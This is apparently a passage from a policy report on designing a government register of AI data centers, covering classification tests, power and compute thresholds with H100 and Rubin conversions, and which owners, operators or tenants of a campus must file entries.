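Declared equipment is the most direct test. The company states how many accelerators it has installed and of what type, and the site counts as an AI site above a certain number. This separates AI sites from cryptocurrency mines, since most large mines use chips that perform a single calculation and cannot train a model. The rule should count accelerators rather than servers. Server counts work for ordinary data centers, where each machine uses little power, but they understate the size of an AI site.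 A second California bill in the Caltech collection, AB 2619, sorts data centers into three types by size. The largest type has more than 10,000 servers and draws more than 25 megawatts, while the other two draw no more than 25. An AI site with 5,000 servers of eight accelerators each would draw roughly 80 megawatts and fit none of the three.

This test also depends on honest answers, and on a rule that makes new equipment a reason to update the entry.

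A main-purpose test classifies a site by its main use. NERC's August draft sets such a test for computing in general with the word "primarily", but does not specify whether to measure floor area, equipment or power. A November 2025 proposal by Texas's grid operator, described in the NERC conference slides, is more exact. It would apply to a large load if electronic load, specifically computing, makes up at least 50 percent of the site's demand.

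That formula would miss many large sites if a drafter applied it to AI instead of computing. A 300-megawatt cloud campus that devotes 120 megawatts to AI would fail a 50 percent test, even though its AI halls could hold about 60,000 accelerators. A fixed amount of AI equipment is therefore a better trigger for registration than AI's share of the site.

Physical signs matter most when a company hasn't declared anything or the regulator doubts its declaration. Total power alone is a poor sign that a site is used for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying international AI agreements, cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, so that much power does not distinguish an AI data center from others. A site drawing one megawatt, roughly what 1,000 H100s use, could also be a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse.

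The density of that power is more revealing. Operators mount servers in racks, and *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) reports that air alone cannot cool a rack that draws more than roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts, which is now common in clusters of graphics processors. Three or four of the eight-chip machines measured by the Congressional Research Service's source would reach that range. Operators of AI sites have therefore turned to liquid cooling, which needs pipes and pumps that an inspector can recognize. But some cryptocurrency miners also use liquid cooling, and an older AI hall with widely spaced servers may still use air.

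Xie and colleagues combined several such signs to find AI sites around the world for an emissions estimate, because published records rarely state what a data center is used for. They compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centers from public evidence, counting all the buildings on a campus as one facility. They then examined 451 candidates and found 181 with specific public evidence of AI hardware, AI work or purpose-built infrastructure.

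The researchers used these known sites to train a gradient-boosted decision tree, a model that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. Its inputs were power capacity, rack density, type of cooling, use of liquid cooling, overall size and power usage effectiveness (total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment). The researchers then turned the model's patterns into simpler rules that combine thresholds for different signs. The final list contains 391 AI facilities, about 4 percent of the inventory, so more than half of them appear to have been identified by these rules instead of direct evidence.

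The study had no list of confirmed non-AI sites. If the researchers found no evidence of AI at a site, they labeled it unresolved, since its owner might not have published anything. They therefore could not calculate how often a rule wrongly labels an ordinary data center as an AI site. Instead, they tested each rule on companies the model had not seen. They calculated a score by dividing the share of known AI sites among the facilities the rule selected by the share in the whole test group. If 10 percent of the selected facilities and 2 percent of the whole group were known AI sites, the rule would score five. A score above one means the rule finds known AI sites more often than chance would, but it does not prove that any particular site runs AI.

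For borderline facilities, the researchers varied the evidence slightly 5,000 times and recorded how often each facility fell in the AI group. They warn that the resulting weight is neither a fully calibrated probability that the facility is an AI site nor the share of its electricity that AI uses. They describe the whole method as a screen, not a yes-or-no classifier.

That makes the score a poor basis for a legal duty, because a company could not tell from a score whether it had to register, and a court could not fine it for guessing wrong. A regulator would do better to use the score to choose which sites to question. The score would also work better for a regulator than it did for the researchers, who depended on what companies chose to publish, because a regulator could require every large data center to state its rack density and cooling.

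A register could avoid most of the classification problem by requiring every computing site above the size threshold, including those run by banks and cryptocurrency miners, to report how many accelerators it has. Ordinary data centers would file a short form reporting few or none. The regulator could compare the reports with physical signs of AI computing and look first at any site that reports no accelerators but has liquid-cooled racks drawing 100 kilowatts each.

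## Setting the size threshold

Drafters can set the registration threshold in electrical capacity, number of accelerators, or peak operations per second. The conversion rates between these measures change with every generation of chips, so two thresholds that cover the same sites today will cover different ones in a few years.

### Power, accelerators and operations

Electrical capacity is the easiest measure to check. The utility knows how much power it has agreed to supply and meters what it delivers, and outsiders can make a fair estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates a site's power from satellite images, permits and company disclosures (*Methodology*). But a megawatt threshold covers a lot of computing unrelated to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that more than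 80 percent of data-center power went to non-AI work, though AI's share has probably grown since. A fixed threshold would also become outdated quickly, because chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, according to another estimate cited in the paper.

A threshold based on the number of accelerators leaves out banks and most cryptocurrency mines. The company that runs the machines can get the number from its inventory, and an inspector can check it by walking the aisles, but the utility can't know it and a landlord may not. Every accelerator counts the same, so a hall of old chips might have to register while a much faster hall with fewer, newer chips does not. Drafters also have to define what counts as one accelerator. NVIDIA's specifications for its current Vera Rubin rack list 72 graphics processors and 1,296 chips, including memory, so a rule that counted "chips"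 could overstate the number of accelerators by a factor of 18.

Peak operations per second comes closest to what an AI regulator wants to know. No instrument measures it, so the company multiplies the number of accelerators by the speed the manufacturer lists, and the result is only as accurate as the company's inventory. The measure remains useful as chips get faster, since each faster chip counts for more. But it assumes that every chip runs at full speed, and two sites with the same peak rate can perform very differently if one has a slower network or less memory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would limit accelerator memory as well as speed to make it harder to split a forbidden training run among small clusters.

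None of these figures measures how capable a model is. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar warned on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that computing thresholds may miss high-performing models. This is a serious problem for a rule that decides which models are dangerous, but less of a problem for a register that only lists where large amounts of computing are. Still, a drafter who expects small models to become dangerous has a reason to set the threshold lower.

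### From megawatts to operations

The conversion takes two steps:

accelerators = site power ÷ (overhead factor × power per accelerator)

peak rate = accelerators × rate per accelerator

The overhead factor accounts for everything at the site that draws power besides the accelerators. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the accelerators' rated power by 1.82 to include ordinary processors, network switches and storage, a figure derived from the specifications of NVIDIA's H100 servers. For cooling and electrical losses, Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.4 when an AI data center runs at its peak. Multiplying the two gives an overhead factor of about 2.55.

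An H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to NVIDIA's data sheet, so each one needs about 1.78 kilowatts of site power. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 56,000 of them.

For the second step, the H100 data sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, assuming the chip uses sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity the rate is half as high, according to the University of Tübingen's description of its own H100s. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal excluded sparsity, so a company would have had to use the lower figure, 989 trillion. At that rate, reaching the proposal's threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s, which need about 180 megawatts.

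The number of H100s needed to reach the threshold depends on precision, which is the number of bits a chip uses for each number it multiplies. Using fewer bits makes the chip faster but less exact. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so at 8-bit precision about 50,500 H100s, on a site of 90 megawatts, reach the same threshold. The Federal Register text refers to a cluster's theoretical maximum "for AI training" and does not specify a precision. A company with 75,000 H100s would be a quarter below the threshold at 16-bit precision and nearly 50 percent above it at 8-bit, so the company and the department could disagree about which precision applies.

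### A newer chip under the same threshold

NVIDIA's current accelerator, the Rubin, shows how much a new generation changes these results. NVIDIA states that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 of them. If the 100 megawatts covers the whole site, each Rubin needs 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the overhead. NVIDIA's June 2026 data sheet lists preliminary speeds for the Rubin of 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and 17,500 trillion at 8-bit, both without sparsity.

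| | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Site power per accelerator | 1.78 kW | 2.5 kW |
| Accelerators on a 50 MW site | 28,000 | 20,000 |
| Peak rate of that site at 16-bit, per second | 0.28 × 10^20 | 0.8 × 10^20 |
| Peak rate of that site at 8-bit, per second | 0.55 × 10^20 | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| Site power needed for 10^20 at 16-bit | 180 MW | 63 MW |
| Site power needed for 10^20 at 8-bit | 90 MW | 14 MW |

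A site just under 50 megawatts, the figure in NERC's August draft, used to hold at most about half the computing capacity at which Commerce wanted sites reported, even at 8-bit precision. Filled with Rubin accelerators, the same site can hold three and a half times Commerce's threshold and still stay off a 50-megawatt register. It would hold fewer accelerators than before, so a threshold based on their number would also have become looser.

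NVIDIA says a project in Japan with a company called Noetra will use 27,500 Rubin GPUs. Their combined peak rate at 16-bit precision would be 1.1 × 10^20 operations per second, just over the Commerce threshold. The project would draw about 69 megawatts, so the same facility in Texas would fall below that state's 75-megawatt definition of a large load.

Existing sites also change as their owners replace chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has 237 megawatts for computing equipment and the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s. It projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Computing capacity would grow to about 4.5 times its present level while power grew by only two-thirds, so a register that recorded only megawatts would understate the expansion.

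The overhead factor changes between generations too. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per processor for another configuration of the Rubin. Applying the H100's factor of 2.55 gives about 22,000 Rubins on a 100-megawatt site, just over half NVIDIA's own number. A regulator should therefore publish a conversion figure for each type of accelerator and update the list as new accelerators go on sale.

Precision causes even larger differences on new chips. A Rubin performs 35,000 trillion operations per second in the 4-bit format that NVIDIA offers for training, so a 7-megawatt site could reach 10^20 operations per second. A Rubin performs only 250 trillion per second on 8-bit integers (whole numbers), so a company would need 400,000 of them and a gigawatt of power to reach the same speed. The Commerce text gives both integer and floating-point operations (floating-point numbers can have fractions) as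 examples of operations to count.

Total processing performance, the unit used in American export rules, removes most of this problem because it multiplies the number of operations by their length in bits. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits. A Rubin scores 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 or 4 bits. If the regulator always uses the highest score, one Rubin counts as nearly nine H100s, and a 28-megawatt site with 11,300 Rubins counts as 100,000 H100s.

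A drafter who sets the threshold in "H100-equivalents" also has to specify how to calculate them. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed. Scher and colleagues define the unit in two ways, as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and as a total processing performance score of 15,824. The two definitions agree for an H100, but a Rubin counts as four H100s under the first and almost nine under the second.

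### What a 50-megawatt threshold captures

NERC chose 50 megawatts by comparing how much electrical load each threshold would cover. It expected the load from American data centers to reach 79,502 megawatts by the end of 2027. According to Brinckman, a threshold of 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts would cover 68,228 megawatts, or 86 percent. Raising the threshold to 75 megawatts would reduce that to 63,960 megawatts, or 80 percent.

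The difference is 4,268 megawatts. If it consists of sites between 50 and 75 megawatts, the lower threshold adds between 57 and 85 sites. For a regulator concerned only with the grid, covering the extra capacity is well worth registering that many more sites.

The 86 percent covers a much smaller share of the country's sites. Even if every captured site drew only 50 megawatts, there would be at most 1,364 of them, and the United States already had about 5,000 data centers in 2024. The real number is probably far lower. The 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, or about 200 megawatts each, and at that average NERC would capture about 340 sites. An AI register can acceptably miss most small sites because many of them do ordinary work, and leaving them out keeps the list short.

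The amount of AI computing that NERC's threshold would miss is harder to estimate. About 11,300 megawatts would remain outside it. NERC had no reason to estimate how much of that power would go to AI, and the share can't be determined from its figures. If a tenth of the power ran Rubins, there would be about 450,000 of them, with a combined peak rate of 18 times the Commerce threshold at 16-bit precision.

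Even a good estimate of AI computing would not measure risk. Scher and Thiergart argue that the amount of computing worth monitoring depends on which activity is dangerous. The first, general stage of training usually needs the most computing, so a register of large sites suits a government worried about new models. Adapting or using an existing model can take much less, so a threshold near 50 megawatts would miss most of the danger from those activities.

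An AI register also need not include NERC's voltage requirement. A 60-megawatt site supplied at 69 kilovolts does not meet NERC's criteria but can train the same models as one supplied at 138 kilovolts.

### Treaty proposals with far lower thresholds

*How to Catch a GPU* compares several treaty proposals that set much lower limits. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre would require a license for computing above 10^18 operations per second, about 1,000 H100s, and ban anything above 10^20. He would therefore ban clusters above the size at which the Commerce Department would only have asked for a report. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets both limits ten times lower. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents.

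The power figures below assume 1.78 kilowatts per H100, as calculated above. The counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim and include data centers of every kind. *How to Catch a GPU* derived the range for one megawatt from the study's figures for larger and smaller sites.

| Threshold | H100s at 16-bit | Site power | Closest count of data centers worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, Scher and colleagues | 16 | 0.03 MW | — |
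| License, *A Narrow Path* | 100 | 0.2 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW |
| License, *Keep the Future Human* | 1,000 | 2 MW | 1,325 to 30,000 above 1 MW |
| Ban, *A Narrow Path* | 10,000 | 18 MW | 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW |
| Ban, *Keep the Future Human*; report, Commerce proposal | 100,000 | 180 MW | — |

These counts are old for such a fast-growing industry. Pilz and Heim were only 70 percent confident in their range for sites above 10 megawatts, and it probably left out many Chinese facilities and many that companies run for themselves. Since 2023, developers have built AI campuses of more than 1,000 megawatts. There are almost certainly more large sites now, but the counts still show roughly how much a lower threshold would enlarge a register. Going from 10 megawatts to 0.1 multiplies the number of sites by 8 to 90.

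Scher and colleagues justify their threshold of 16 H100s by how long that many chips would take to do the training they want to prevent. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the amount above which the draft treaty would require monitoring, and two years to reach 10^24, the amount it would ban. They also cost around $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. The draft allows for a lower limit, perhaps eight, and makes its technical body responsible for changing the number as needed, although clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be difficult to detect. Two Rubins already exceed the 16-H100 limit in total processing performance.

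A treaty needs such a low threshold because a government that breaks it can divide a training run among many data centers. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s, which a country might split among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Even if this cost 30 percent more, a government could afford it. Each data center would draw only about 6 megawatts and resemble hundreds of others. They consider a focus on data centers more workable in domestic regulation, where companies have less reason and less ability to hide. A domestic register can therefore set a much higher threshold, provided that it counts sites with fast links between them as one.

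### Contracted, installed and used capacity

A 50-megawatt threshold could apply to any of several quantities at the same site. The utility may have agreed to supply 300 megawatts, the owner may have installed equipment that could draw 120, and metered use may average 80. NERC's August draft uses "total connected Load", which most naturally refers to the installed equipment, whether or not it is running.

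Average power use is a poor basis for a threshold. Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A site that could draw 60 megawatts would therefore average 36 to 48 megawatts, which is below a 50-megawatt threshold. The site could also cross the threshold from year to year as demand changed, even if its computing power stayed the same. Measured use is still worth reporting because it helps a regulator check whether the declared machines are running.

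A company contracts for power before any accelerators arrive, so a threshold based on contracted capacity gives the regulator time to ask about plans. It also covers a campus from the start, even if the campus opens in stages. Suppose a company contracts for 300 megawatts and opens a 40-megawatt hall every six months. If the threshold were instead 50 megawatts of installed equipment, the first hall would stay off the register for six months, although it could hold 16,000 Rubins with a combined 8-bit peak rate of 2.8 × 10^20 operations per second.

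But a contract can greatly overstate what exists, because some projects never go ahead and others take a decade to reach full size. A drafter can deal with this by letting the contract trigger a first register entry, marked as planned, and then requiring the company to report its installed capacity as each hall opens. The threshold for operating sites would use installed capacity.

The threshold must also be defined by either total power or IT load, which is the power available to the computing equipment. Epoch AI puts total power at 20 to 50 percent above IT load. Two sites with 40 megawatts of identical equipment might therefore draw 48 and 60 megawatts in total, and a 50-megawatt threshold would cover only the one with worse cooling. Using IT load avoids this but requires a meter inside the building, which the utility does not read. Total power is the better first trigger because being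 easy to check matters more than this small unfairness.

The threshold also depends on which accelerators count, since they may be on order, in storage, installed or broken. The draft treaty counts every broken or surplus chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. That makes sense between governments that distrust each other. A domestic register could count only installed accelerators toward the threshold and list spares separately, so that it still shows what a company has in storage.

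### Changing the threshold

The Commerce Department planned to update its thresholds as technology advanced. It told small businesses that this "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time", so it evidently expected to raise them. Scher and Thiergart give reasons to lower them. They cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. They calculate that a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024, and they expect these improvements to come faster if AI automates AI research.

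Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on what the register is for. A government that wants to know who could build a model with a particular dangerous ability has to lower it as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a threshold of 10^20 would have to fall to about 10^19 after two years. A government that only wants to follow the leading developers can raise it, because the companies with the most computing power tend to have the most capable models even as methods improve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the leading site at about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024 and projected 1.4 million for the leading site in 2026. A threshold of 100,000 once matched the largest site but is now a small fraction of the largest site's capacity.

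Keeping the computing threshold fixed for several years would be a reasonable compromise. A fixed threshold would gradually cover more companies, which suits the first aim, without requiring a new argument about danger every year.

A power threshold meant to represent a fixed amount of computing has to fall as chips become more efficient. With computing per watt improving by 1.6 times a year, a threshold of 50 megawatts would have to fall to 31 after one year, 20 after two and 12 after three. Legislators are unlikely to amend a statute that often, but they could write the computing threshold into the law and have the agency recalculate the equivalent in megawatts each year from its published list of accelerators.

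The agency would also need a way to change the threshold quickly when something unexpected happens. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. A domestic agency could have a similar power, but companies would need a grace period, because a sudden reduction could put hundreds of them in breach. For individual sites near the threshold, a drafter could borrow from NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), which provides for exceptions to its registration criteria.

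### The case for a two-part test

MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has already proposed combining two measures, a customer's total power demand and the demand from its information technology equipment (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). Any customer above 50 megawatts would be a large load. A large load would also be a "computational load" if at least 25 megawatts of its demand came from information technology equipment. MISO could then impose some requirements on data centers without applying them to other large loads, such as a steel mill with a server room.

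An AI register could use electrical power to decide which data centers must submit a short form listing their accelerators, and computing capacity to decide which must file a full entry. Utility records would give the regulator a list of companies that must submit the short form, which an accelerator count alone cannot provide.

The power threshold must be low enough that every site above the computing threshold receives a form. If the computing threshold is 100,000 H100-equivalents in total processing performance, a site with Rubins can reach it on 28 megawatts, so the power threshold must be lower than that. NERC's 50 megawatts would already be too high, because a site just below it could hold 177,000 H100-equivalents without receiving a form. A threshold of 10 megawatts would stay low enough for about two years if chips keep improving by a factor of 1.6 a year. It would also mean more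 short forms, most of them from companies with few or no accelerators.

The computing threshold should also apply by itself. A company that exceeds it would have to register even if its site is too small to receive the form, so recalculating the megawatts late would not release the company from that duty.

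## Who must register: owned, leased and operator-run campuses

Once a site exceeds the threshold, some company has to file its entry and keep it current. If a single company owns, runs and uses the site, it is the obvious one to register, but a rule that works in that case may fail when the user leases the campus or an operator runs it for someone else.

### Four rules for choosing the registrant

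The simplest rule requires the building's owner to register. Land records identify the owner, and buildings usually change hands less often than computing contracts do. But an owner who leases out only the building shell may know little about the machines inside.

Texas requires operators to register cryptocurrency mines. Carrasco and Salazar (2024), in *Virtual Currency Mining Registration with the Public Utility Commission of Texas*, describe the version the state first proposed. It covered mines with a load above 75 megawatts that could interrupt at least a tenth of their peak demand, and operators had to renew the registration by March 1 each year. The final rule requires a new mine to register within one working day of receiving power, according to the National Law Review. Operators can usually answer questions about equipment because their technicians work beside it. But an AI campus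 can have one operator for the power and cooling and another for the servers, so the law must specify which one files.

A rule can also base the duty on who holds the accelerators instead of who holds the building. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required reports from any company "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of a large cluster. The Federal Register text defines a dozen terms, but not acquiring, developing or possession. Suppose a finance company buys 100,000 accelerators and leases them to a cloud company, which installs them in its own halls and rents them all to an AI developer. The finance company has acquired the cluster, and the cloud company has probably come into possession of it. The developer uses the machines only over a network and has arguably done neither. It would have to report any training run above 10^26 operations, but it might owe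 no report if it used the cluster only to serve finished models.

Finally, the law can make the owner, the operator and the holder of the accelerators jointly responsible for registering. The regulator can then demand an entry from any of them without first working out which one the law covers. But a joint duty could produce three entries that disagree, or no entry if each company assumes that another has filed. To prevent this, the law has to name one company to file first and make the others responsible for the parts of the entry they know about.

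None of these rules guarantees that the regulator learns who uses the compute. A drafter has to decide separately who files the entry and which companies it names.

### Why NERC replaced one registrant with two

The single category in NERC's April 2026 draft could cover both a landlord and its tenant, though they control different things. The law firm Snell & Wilmer warned in *FERC Moves to Bring Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) that a landlord that registers while its tenant controls the equipment may need new contractual rights to obtain information and enforce technical requirements. It added that many existing contracts may not clearly assign responsibility for submitting data.

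In July, Wharton (2026) reported in *Project 2026-02 Outreach* that, after industry feedback, NERC expected to separate owners from operators, and the August draft did so. NERC did not explain the split in its notice, but the accompanying standards suggest a practical reason.

The standards give the owner and the operator different duties. As Meier summarizes them, the owner supplies the data for simulating the site, installs recorders on its circuit breakers and sets up a process for choosing protection settings. The operator maintains a communication link with the companies that run the grid and trains its staff to follow spoken instructions. A landlord with no control room can't answer the grid operator's calls around the clock, and a contractor who runs the hall may have no authority to replace a breaker.

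The split also matches NERC's existing rules for power plants and transmission lines, which register owners and operators separately. Henry and Quigley (2026), in *Texas RE Update*, noted that some large loads may already belong in those older categories. For example, an energy company that owns a big enough power plant on an AI campus may have to register as a generator owner. They also quoted the federal regulation behind the registry, which requires each "user, owner and operator" of the high-voltage grid to register. "User" here means a user of the grid, and the August draft has no category for companies that use a site's computing.

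Suppose a property company owns a campus, a contractor operates it, a cloud company rents every hall and an AI developer uses all the machines. NERC would register the property company and the contractor. It would register the cloud company or the developer only if that company also counted as an owner or operator. That suits NERC because, as Wharton explained, its drafters wanted to find whoever can reduce a risk to the grid. An AI developer usually doesn't control the breakers.

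An AI register that copies NERC's definitions should also drop "and maintains" from the definition of an owner. The text that Brinckman presented defines an owner as the entity that "owns and maintains" the site, but many commercial leases require the tenant to maintain the building. Under such a lease, neither the landlord nor the tenant does both, so each could argue that it is not the owner.

### Occupants on the Texas tax list

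The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Data Centers in Texas* goes further than NERC's registry. It lists projects registered for the state's data-center tax exemption, some as "qualifying data centers" and others as "qualifying large data center projects". It has columns for each project's owner, occupant and operator, with a registration number for each name. It also gives the date the registration took effect and, for some projects, the date the exemption ends. The list omits power and accelerators, so it can't serve as an AI register, but it is a test of whether companies will name an occupant in public.

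A data center's owner, operator and occupant will often be different companies. At the Barber Lake data center, the owner is Cipher Barber Lake LLC, the operator is Fluidstack USA II and the occupant is Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Anthropic also occupies sites in Abernathy and Hubbard. The Hubbard project has 14 owners and three operators, most with "Nexus" in their names. A rule requiring owners to register would give a regulator 14 possible registrants at Hubbard without identifying Anthropic.

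In other entries the occupant is a company in the middle of the chain. The Lancium Clean Campus in Abilene has ten entries, and the first eight give the occupant as Oracle America Cloud Services. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it had begun training and running models at Abilene on machines that Oracle supplied, but OpenAI is not on the list. Oracle occupies the buildings in the ordinary sense, so the entries may be correct. In the last two entries, from June 2026, the building companies are their own occupants. They may not have had a tenant when they registered, or the tenant may not have needed to appear.

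Google's entries show that companies don't use the columns consistently. At the Alamo Data Center, Design LLC is the occupant and Google is the operator, but at a site in Fort Worth the roles are reversed. For Project Goodnight, the comptroller lists only GN DC1, LLC and GN DC2, LLC, although Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe-Google campus became Texas co-location test case* links both Google and the developer Crusoe to the project.

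Some occupants appear to be financing vehicles, which are companies set up to hold assets or borrow against them. The occupant is Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC at the Cedarvale site and Lambda Cloud Fund II MCI DAL, LLC at DFW-04. In both cases a related company is listed as operator, so a reader can guess which business uses the site. Companies such as Paile LLC, the occupant at five sites, pose a separate problem of concealment because their names don't show who is behind them.

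The list also has simpler gaps. Five entries have an occupant and an operator but no owner, so the regulator couldn't assume that the owner would always be named, even though ownership is the most stable role. Every entry has exactly one occupant, even where it has several owners or operators, so the list can't represent a hall with thirty tenants.

Even so, the list is useful evidence for an AI register, because companies have accepted a public occupant field in exchange for a tax break, and that field sometimes names an AI developer that NERC would miss. Its main weakness is that "occupant" can mean anyone from a financing vehicle to the company whose models run on the machines. An AI register would have to explicitly require the name of the compute user.

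### The four rules on seven sites

SpaceX's Starbase Super Compute Facility in Texas is the easiest case. SpaceX owns, occupies and operates it, so SpaceX would have to register under any of the four rules. If it later rented some of the machines to another AI developer, it would still be the registrant, but the entry would no longer list everyone using the compute.

Amazon opened its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, in 2025 to train and run Anthropic's models on chips that Amazon designs. Amazon owns the site, operates it and holds the accelerators, so the registrant is again the same under all four rules. Amazon's entry could be complete and accurate under any of them without mentioning Anthropic. The Texas list would probably have the same gap, since Amazon fills all three columns for its own Pecos Ranch site.

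The Abilene campus divides the roles among more companies. An owner rule would cover the companies that own the buildings, such as Abilene DC 4, LLC. An operator rule would cover Oracle and Lancium, which both appear as operators. A possession rule would probably cover Oracle, which supplies the computing. A joint rule would apply to all of these companies but not to OpenAI.

Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, has the opposite problem. Meta announced in October 2025 that a joint venture would own the campus, with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital holding 80 percent and Meta holding 20 percent. Meta would manage the property and lease the whole campus back for an initial four years, with options to extend. Requiring the operator to register would therefore identify Meta, the likely compute user, while requiring the owner to register would identify the joint venture.

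At Barber Lake, Cipher would file under an owner rule and Fluidstack under an operator rule. The Texas list does not show who bought the accelerators, so it is unclear who would file under a possession rule.

A landlord with many tenants might own and operate a building that holds the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. One tenant has 90,000, another has 60,000, and fifty small tenants have 1,000 each. The tenants own their machines and run separate networks. If the register's threshold is 100,000, no tenant reaches it, so a possession rule applied to each tenant would produce no entry. An owner or operator rule would register the landlord, provided that the law counts the whole site. Florida's electricity law counts the whole site when it classifies large power customers. According to the Compute Law Blog, if the tenants at one site together reach 50 megawatts, the entire site is a large load customer,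 even if each tenant is far below that level.

Cedarvale is an example of a site where a finance company may hold the accelerators. Ionic Digital Cedarvale owns the site, an Nscale company and an Ionic company operate it, and the occupant is the Nscale company used for borrowing. If the borrowing company bought the accelerators, then it acquired the cluster but the Nscale operator possesses it, so each could say that the other should report.

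The table assumes the ownership and operating roles given above. For the Indiana, Abilene and Louisiana campuses, the compute user is the one the companies announced in 2025.

| Site | Owner files | Operator files | Whoever acquires or possesses the cluster files | All three file jointly | Compute user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starbase, Texas | SpaceX | SpaceX | Probably SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX, if it keeps the machines for itself |
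| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Abilene, Texas, first eight entries | Building companies | Oracle and Lancium | Probably Oracle | Building companies, Oracle and Lancium | OpenAI |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana | Joint venture | Meta | Probably Meta | Joint venture and Meta | Meta |
| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher | Fluidstack | Unclear | Cipher, Fluidstack and the holder | Anthropic, the listed occupant |
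| Invented hall with 52 tenants | Landlord | Landlord | Nobody | Landlord | Up to 52 companies |
| Cedarvale, Texas | Ionic | Nscale and Ionic | Borrowing vehicle, operator or both | All of these | Not on the list |

An owner rule identifies the compute user only at Starbase. An operator rule also identifies it in Louisiana, and a possession rule probably does as well. The joint rule requires more companies to register but doesn't identify the compute user at any more campuses than the operator rule does. At New Carlisle and Abilene, which serve two of the best-known AI developers, no choice of registrant is enough to identify the compute user.

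Some company will therefore always have to register, whether a campus is owned, leased or operator-run. But the register covers all three arrangements equally well only if each entry must also name the compute user.

### Which roles an entry must name

Every added name makes an entry harder to keep accurate, so a drafter should include a role only if leaving it out would hide something the regulator needs. Four roles pass this test:

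- The **owner** of the site can let an inspector onto the property and will probably still be there after a tenant leaves.
- The **operator** can count the machines and keeps the records of what it has installed.
- The **holder of the accelerators**, meaning whoever owns them, may be able to sell them or move them to another site. At Cedarvale this might be a company that neither owns nor operates the building.
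- The **compute user** is the company a government most wants to know about, and at Abilene it would be missing without a field of its own.

A lender doesn't need a separate role in the register. BTW Media's *Who Can Stop the Job*, an article about a business with 22,000 graphics processors, observes that a lender can restrict asset sales and new borrowing. It also argues that whoever admits users and schedules their jobs controls the capacity a customer can use. A lender with a claim on the chips has no part in either task unless the borrower defaults. If it then takes the chips, the register should name it as their holder.

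The definition of the compute user needs the most care. It should cover the company that decides which AI models the machines train or run, even if that company gets its access to the building through other companies. At Abilene, Oracle would not be the compute user if OpenAI makes those decisions. People who send questions to a chatbot are not compute users, because the company that serves the model decides what runs on the machines. A cloud company that offers a downloaded open-weight model to its customers would be the compute user, because it chose to run that model.

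Several parties may also share one role, as the 14 owners at Hubbard do. Each entry should therefore mark one company in each role as the contact and identify that company's ultimate parent.

### Who files when several companies share a campus

The operator of the servers should file first, because it can answer the most questions from its own records. If nobody has filed by the deadline, the duty should fall on the site's owner, whom the regulator can look for in the land records. This default is needed because companies will argue about who is responsible. Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* estimated that a data center could face a penalty of $17.5 million if it broke a future standard and caused a loss of load like the 1,500-megawatt one of July 2024. An AI register would probably carry smaller penalties, but even a fraction of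 that sum would give a company reason to claim that another company at the site had to register.

The operator may not know who the compute user is, and its contract may forbid it to ask. The law can avoid this problem by requiring each company to name only the company it deals with directly. At Abilene, the building companies would name Oracle as their tenant, and Oracle would name OpenAI as its customer. Neither the building companies nor Lancium would have to investigate or vouch for OpenAI. The regulator would combine the statements into one entry and question any companies whose statements conflicted.

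Each company could send its part of the registration directly to the regulator. A landlord would then not need the contractual rights that Snell & Wilmer expects hosts to negotiate under NERC's scheme, and a tenant could keep its customer's name from the landlord. The confidentiality rules would determine whether the public should see that name.

Under this arrangement, as under customer screening, a cloud company would have to tell the government about a customer. But the duty would be much narrower, applying only at registered sites and only to customers that use a large amount of computing there.

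### How large a tenant must be before the entry names it

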